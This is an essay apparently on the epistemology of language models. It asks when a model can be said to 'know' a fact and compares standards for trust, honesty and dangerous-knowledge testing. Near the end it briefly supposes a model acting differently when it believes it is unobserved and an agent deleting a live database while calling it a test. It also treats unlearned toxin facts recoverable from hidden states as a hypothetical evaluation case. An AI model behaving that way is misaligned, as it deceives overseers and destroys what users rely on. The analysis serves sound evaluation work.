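A language model may recall "Honolulu" and "Chicago" in the same way, but someone who asks it where Obama was born still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Craig (1990) argued that people have a concept of knowledge because they constantly face this decision about one another. He imagined a small community in which someone wants to find out whether a tiger is approaching. Fred, at the top of a tree, can see further than anyone on the ground. The villagers need a way to pick out good informants like Fred, and Craig thought that this was the core function of "knows".

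Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*, set out what Craig expected of a good informant on whether *p*. The informant should be

1. as likely to be right about *p* as the inquirer's needs require;
2. honest;
3. able to make the inquirer believe *p*;
4. within reach here and now;
5. understandable; and
6. recognisable to the inquirer as a good informant on *p*.

These conditions aren't strict, since people use the concept even when some of them fail. Condition 6 depends on what Craig called indicator properties, which are signs that the inquirer can detect and that correlate closely with being right. Fred's indicator property is that he is up the tree.

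The concept of knowledge becomes stricter when people recommend informants to each other. Someone who recommends an informant may not know how much the listener has at stake. A recommendation that suits everybody must satisfy the most demanding listener, who won't accept an informant who is right by luck. This would explain why a person who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't seem to know the time.

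Other philosophers think that we use "knows" mainly to signal that an inquiry can stop, or to separate blameworthy from blameless behaviour. Kusch and McKenna reply that a concept can have several functions.

### How people recognise who knows

Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) argue in *Knowledge before belief* that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief, so people can judge what someone knows without first working out what they believe. Apes and monkeys keep track of what others know, but there is little evidence that they keep track of beliefs. Children make predictions from what people know before they can make them from what people believe. Adults judge faster whether someone "knows" something than whether they "think" it, in French as well as English. In a version of Radford's quiz case, most people said that a student who felt she was guessing knew the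 date, but only a small minority said that she believed it.

Phillips and colleagues suggest that the ability to recognise what others know evolved for learning from them. Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes and you don't know which. If you realise that Anna knows, you can ask or watch her to find out, even though you can't predict where she will look.

Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, accept this only for a basic notion of knowledge, which tracks what someone has seen or heard. If Eve saw Clark Kent enter the house, she knows that Clark Kent is inside, but she may not know that Superman is. Children master that distinction at about four, when they also come to understand false belief. The mature notion of knowledge, which includes this distinction, therefore seems to develop alongside belief attribution.

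Children notice luck surprisingly early, though. In *Lecture 4* of her Oxford series on recognising knowledge, Nagel (2023) describes an experiment with a bag of M&M's. A child finds a pencil in the bag, then watches the experimenter take it out and put M&M's back. The child is then asked whether Elmo, who has seen none of this, will think the closed bag contains M&M's or a pencil. Over 80% of children aged about three and a half correctly said M&M's, but four-and-a-half-year-olds did worse than chance, and performance recovered fully only at six and a half. Some children between the youngest and oldest groups explained that Elmo "doesn't know so he'll have to guess". They saw that he lacked knowledge, but couldn't yet work out that he would still have a true belief.

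According to Nagel, people learn to recognise knowledge much as they learn to recognise faces. They see many examples of knowing and not knowing, and find out from the results when they have misjudged someone. They then classify a new case by whether it is closer to familiar examples of knowledge or of ignorance. This works only if the minds around them don't vary too much. The signs of knowledge that people learn from other humans may not indicate knowledge in a language model.

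### When the signs come apart

Fluency is one such sign. Magnus (2025) points out in *On trusting chatbots* that a person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so readers can reasonably take the style as evidence of expertise. This connection doesn't hold for chatbots because they can write in an expert's style whether or not what they write is true.

We can measure how much a sign is worth by how far it should change the odds that an answer is right:

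odds after = odds before × P(sign | right) / P(sign | wrong).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people who are right about a kidney disease can explain it fluently, and 10% of those who are wrong can. A fluent explanation then multiplies the odds that a person is right by 8, so even odds become 8 to 1. If a model writes fluently 99% of the time whether it is right or wrong, its fluency doesn't change the odds.

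A model's reassurance that its answer is correct can mislead. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing made-up court decisions generated by ChatGPT. When one of them had asked whether the decisions were real, ChatGPT generated a reply stating that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not search. The same statement from a colleague would be good evidence, because most people who say they found something in a database have checked.

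Access to the information is a third sign of knowledge, and the basic notion of knowledge relies on it most. Somebody who has looked in a box usually knows what is in it. But a model can fail to learn a fact that its training text contained, so training on most of the internet does not guarantee that it knows what is there.

Behavioural signs can also make people deny knowledge too readily. A person who willingly answers the same question wrongly ten times probably doesn't know the answer. But a few hundred steps of later training may make a model do this even though its hidden states still favour the right answer.

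In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita calls the attribution of mental states to models a misfire of an ability that evolved for understanding creatures with brains like ours. That explains why our tendency to attribute mental states to a chatbot isn't itself evidence that it has a mind, but it doesn't show that the attributions are wrong. For example, people evolved to understand other people, but they can still be right that a dog knows the way home.

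Nagel thinks that mistakes teach people to attribute knowledge better, so users could in principle learn new signs that a model knows something. But they would have to discover their mistakes, and many never check a chatbot's answers. Developers also change their models often, so a sign that works this year may not work next year.

Reflection doesn't reliably correct the habit either. Nagel (2023), in *Lecture 1*, cites her own finding that people stop saying that someone knows the time from a working clock if the experimenter mentions that clocks sometimes stop. A warning about hallucinations might similarly make users deny that a model knows something, even though the evidence about that model hasn't changed. So it would be unwise to decide what models know by asking whether the word "know" feels right.

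### One standard for every purpose

Under a single, strict standard, a model would know *p* only if *p* is true, a belief-like state with the content *p* guides the model's behaviour across varied conditions, and that state isn't true by luck. This would make claims about different models comparable. It would also suit people who pass recommendations on to strangers, since it is roughly the standard that Craig's most demanding listener wants.

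However, some people who ask what a model knows need something else. A safety team that wants to rule out dangerous knowledge has no reason to care whether the information is correct only by luck. If a model learned the right way to stabilise a toxin from an author who guessed it, the method will still work. It also doesn't matter to the team whether the information normally guides the model's behaviour, as long as somebody could extract it.

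Whether a model is being honest depends on its belief-like state, whether or not that state amounts to knowledge. Suppose a model takes Sydney to be Australia's capital and answers "Canberra" to mislead the user. The model has tried to deceive the user, even though its answer is correct and it doesn't know that Sydney is the capital, since Sydney isn't.

A defender of the strict standard can accept both points by saying that the safety team is asking about recoverable information, the judge of honesty is asking about belief, and both should stop calling it knowledge. This is coherent, but the standard then settles fewer practical questions than people who ask what a model "knows" usually expect. The standard also needs an agreed account of knowledge, which the philosophers and computer scientists that Fierro and colleagues surveyed didn't have.

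### A standard for each purpose

The alternative is to let the standard depend on what the speaker will do with the answer. For someone deciding whether to trust a model, Craig's condition 1 already includes this, since it asks for as much reliability as the inquirer's needs require. Let *r* be the chance that the answer is right, *G* what the user gains by acting on a right answer without checking it, and *L* what a wrong one costs. Acting without checking pays if

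*r* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *L*, which means *r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If skipping a check of a model's answer about a restaurant's closing time saves ten minutes, and a wrong answer wastes thirty, the answer needs to be more than 75% likely to be right. If the question is about a drug dose, and the user would rather lose 100,000 minutes than get it wrong, the threshold rises to 99.99%. What Paul calls instrumental knowledge may be enough for the restaurant question.

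The other purposes need different evidence:

- To rule out dangerous knowledge, testers have to show that no practical method recovers the information, so one readout that finds it is enough to block the claim.
- To judge honesty, investigators need evidence of what the model took to be true when it answered, and of whether that state could have produced a different answer.
- To assign responsibility, they may need to look beyond the model. Suppose that an AI agent deletes a company's live database during what it describes as a test. If its hidden states encoded that the database was live, its developer might have built a monitor to catch this. Whether to blame the developer depends on what the developer knew or should have checked.

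Whether a model itself can deserve blame is a further question, which no probe can answer.

If the standard can vary, people can choose whichever one suits them. A developer could use a low standard when advertising what its model knows and a high one when a regulator asks what it knows about pathogens. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) makes a similar complaint about how people treat chatbots' reports of their own experiences. People dismiss these reports, even though they argue with chatbots and accept their corrections, as they would not with a thermometer. Petruzella argues that people who treat a model as an informant on most subjects need a principled reason to exclude one, and suspects that the real reason is to avoid moral obligations.

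The same demand applies here. A purpose-based standard can meet it if testers base the amount of evidence they require on how serious a mistake would be, and write that requirement down before they see the results. The standard can still cause confusion, because one team can report that a model knows *p* and another that it doesn't, even though they may not disagree about anything.

### Claims about a named readout

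We could avoid confusion by dropping "knows" and reporting what each readout showed. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, from Oliver's Notes, treats "the model knows X" as shorthand for a claim about a particular readout, and asks people to say whether their claims about a model's capabilities rest on its output or its internal states. For example, a researcher would replace "the model knows the capital of Australia" with "a probe on layer 20 ranked Canberra above three other cities, and the model named Canberra in 5 of 100 sampled answers".

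Philosophers who disagree about knowledge can all accept such a report, and other researchers can repeat the measurement. But it leaves out what made the word "knows" useful. A villager wants to know whether to believe Fred, and a description of Fred's eyesight is only part of the answer. Reports about readouts also leave out whether *p* came from a trustworthy source. Someone still has to get from the measurement to a decision, and without the word "knows" they may make the same inference without stating it.

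DeVita's cognitive graphing is a more systematic replacement, which he offers as an alternative to interpretationism. He objects that interpretationists end up crediting even a robot vacuum cleaner with wanting to clean. He also rejects Chalmers's compromise, on which models have "quasi-beliefs" that carry no commitment to a real psychology, because he thinks that this yields hollow explanations and could miss states that are peculiar to AI. DeVita instead draws a diagram of how information leads from a query to an output:

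K-state: query → information base → output

B-state: query → information base → output + certainty between 0 and 1

K-states are the counterpart of knowing and B-states of believing. For the question "What colour is the sky?", the query opens up a set of possible answers, and the system compares them with its information base, which comes from its training data. If it returns one answer with certainty and the answer is true, it is in a K-state. If it returns several shades of blue with different probabilities, it is in a B-state. (A third type, the D-state, ranks the answers by a goal and corresponds to desire.)

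The diagrams avoid psychological words but still face the problems those words raised. A model that confidently and correctly guesses a birthplace from a surname meets the description of a K-state, as does one that repeats the satirical story about the minister's bees. A model that withholds an answer has no correct output, so it isn't in a K-state whatever its hidden states contain. A network also has no separate information base that researchers can read, so they would have to find the relevant states with probes and interventions. DeVita leaves that work to experimenters, so for now cognitive graphing only provides a vocabulary for describing their results.

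### What each kind of evidence can exclude

Whichever standard we choose, we have to rule out other explanations of the evidence, of which five matter most. The model may have guessed, or it may have relied on a surface cue such as a name. The readout may favour the right answer, as when a model answers YES to every question or a probe learns a pattern from its labels. A probe may find information that the model never uses. Finally, the answer may be true only by luck, because its source happened to be right. The table assumes that researchers have done each test well.

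| Evidence | Guess | Surface cue | Readout bias | Information the model never uses | True by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One correct answer | Only if a lucky hit was very improbable | No | No | No | No |
| Varied questions | Yes | Only the cues that the tester varied | Yes, if the right answers are balanced across formats | Yes, if the answers depend on the fact | Only luck inside the model, such as two errors that cancel |
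| Probe | For a set of questions, not for one answer | Only with a text-only control | Only with controls for the labels | No | No |
| Intervention | Yes, if the effect is repeatable | Partly, if the cue stays the same while the state changes | Partly, if the output changes as the probe predicts | Yes, if removing the state changes the output | No |
| Training-data tracing | No | Partly, if retraining without the text removes the answer | No | No | Yes, if it reaches the writer's own grounds |

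Asking varied questions rules out more alternative explanations than people who distrust behavioural evidence might expect, because a model that keeps answering correctly must be using something to get the answers right. Tracing a fact to the training data doesn't establish whether the model learned it, so tracing has to accompany one of the other tests.

Word frequency is another surface cue, and Oliver's Notes recommends a simple control for it. For many pairs of right and wrong answers, researchers record how strongly the model prefers the right one (*m*) and how much more often that word follows the preceding word in ordinary text (*d*). They then fit the line

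*m* = *a* + *b* × *d*.

The slope *b* measures the effect of frequency, and *a* is the preference that remains when both words are equally common. If *a* is close to zero, frequency may explain the whole preference.

### The forgotten facts

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model to forget 40 facts about toxins, including the fact that additive B, rather than one of three others, stabilises a certain toxin. Before this training, the model answered questions about all 40 facts correctly in every wording. Now it picks a wrong option every time. But a recognition test like Dingeto's, which reads the hidden states for each option, can still be used to identify the right answer to 30 of the 40 questions, including the one about the additive.

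Guessing would give about 10 correct out of 40, and the chance of getting 30 is less than one in a billion. For B alone the evidence is weaker. If the test truly recognises *k* answers and guesses among four options for the rest, then

*k* + (40 − *k*) / 4 = 30, so *k* is about 27.

Roughly 3 of its 30 successes are therefore lucky, and there is about a one in nine chance that B is among them.

A model that had lost the facts should still get about 10 answers right by chance, and would get none right only about once in 100,000 tries. So either the tested model is avoiding the right answers, or it learned particular wrong ones from the developer's training. Asking the questions with new wrong options would help to tell these explanations apart.

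To rule out surface cues and readout bias, the developer can run the same test on a model trained in the same way on text without the 40 facts. If the test picks 30 right answers there as well, they come from the wording or the labels. If it picks 11, the facts left a trace in the original model, but the model may not be able to use it. According to Oliver's Notes, an internal answer might not reach the output because a later component suppresses it, later layers fail to pass it on, the model spreads its probability over many phrasings, or refusal training diverts it. If switching off a suspected component brings "B" back, that component was suppressing it.

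Someone who makes claims only about readouts can already report that the recognition test found 30 of the answers and that the model's own choices found none. Later experiments would not make this report false, although the control could change what people infer from it.

On the strict standard, the developer can say that the model knew about B before the training, if its source was sound, but not yet that it still knows, because nothing shows that the state still guides its behaviour. An indirect task could show this, for example if the model recommends storage conditions that make sense only for B, without naming B. Tracing the fact to a laboratory that measured it would then address the possibility that the source was right by luck.

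The verdicts differ because each purpose has its own standard. Nobody should trust the model's answers on this subject until it has correctly answered new, varied questions. We can't yet call its wrong answer about B a lie, because a trace that the model can't use is no evidence that it took B to be right. Investigators would have more reason to suspect deception if the model wrote "B" in its reasoning and then answered "C", or if it answered correctly whenever it believed that nobody was testing it. If the developer has seen the recognition results and still announces that the training removed the facts, the developer is responsible for misleading people, whatever the model knows.

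When the aim is to rule out dangerous knowledge, the trace is enough to reject the claim that the facts are gone. A stronger test would retrain the model on 10 of the 40 facts and ask about the other 30, which can't be inferred from those 10. The developer should run the same test on the model that was never trained on any of the 40. If the first model answers 24 of the 30 questions correctly and the second answers 8, about what guessing would give, then the information survived in a form that an attacker could recover with little retraining. If both get about 8, this method of recovery has failed, and the developer would have to try others before claiming that the model no longer knows the facts.
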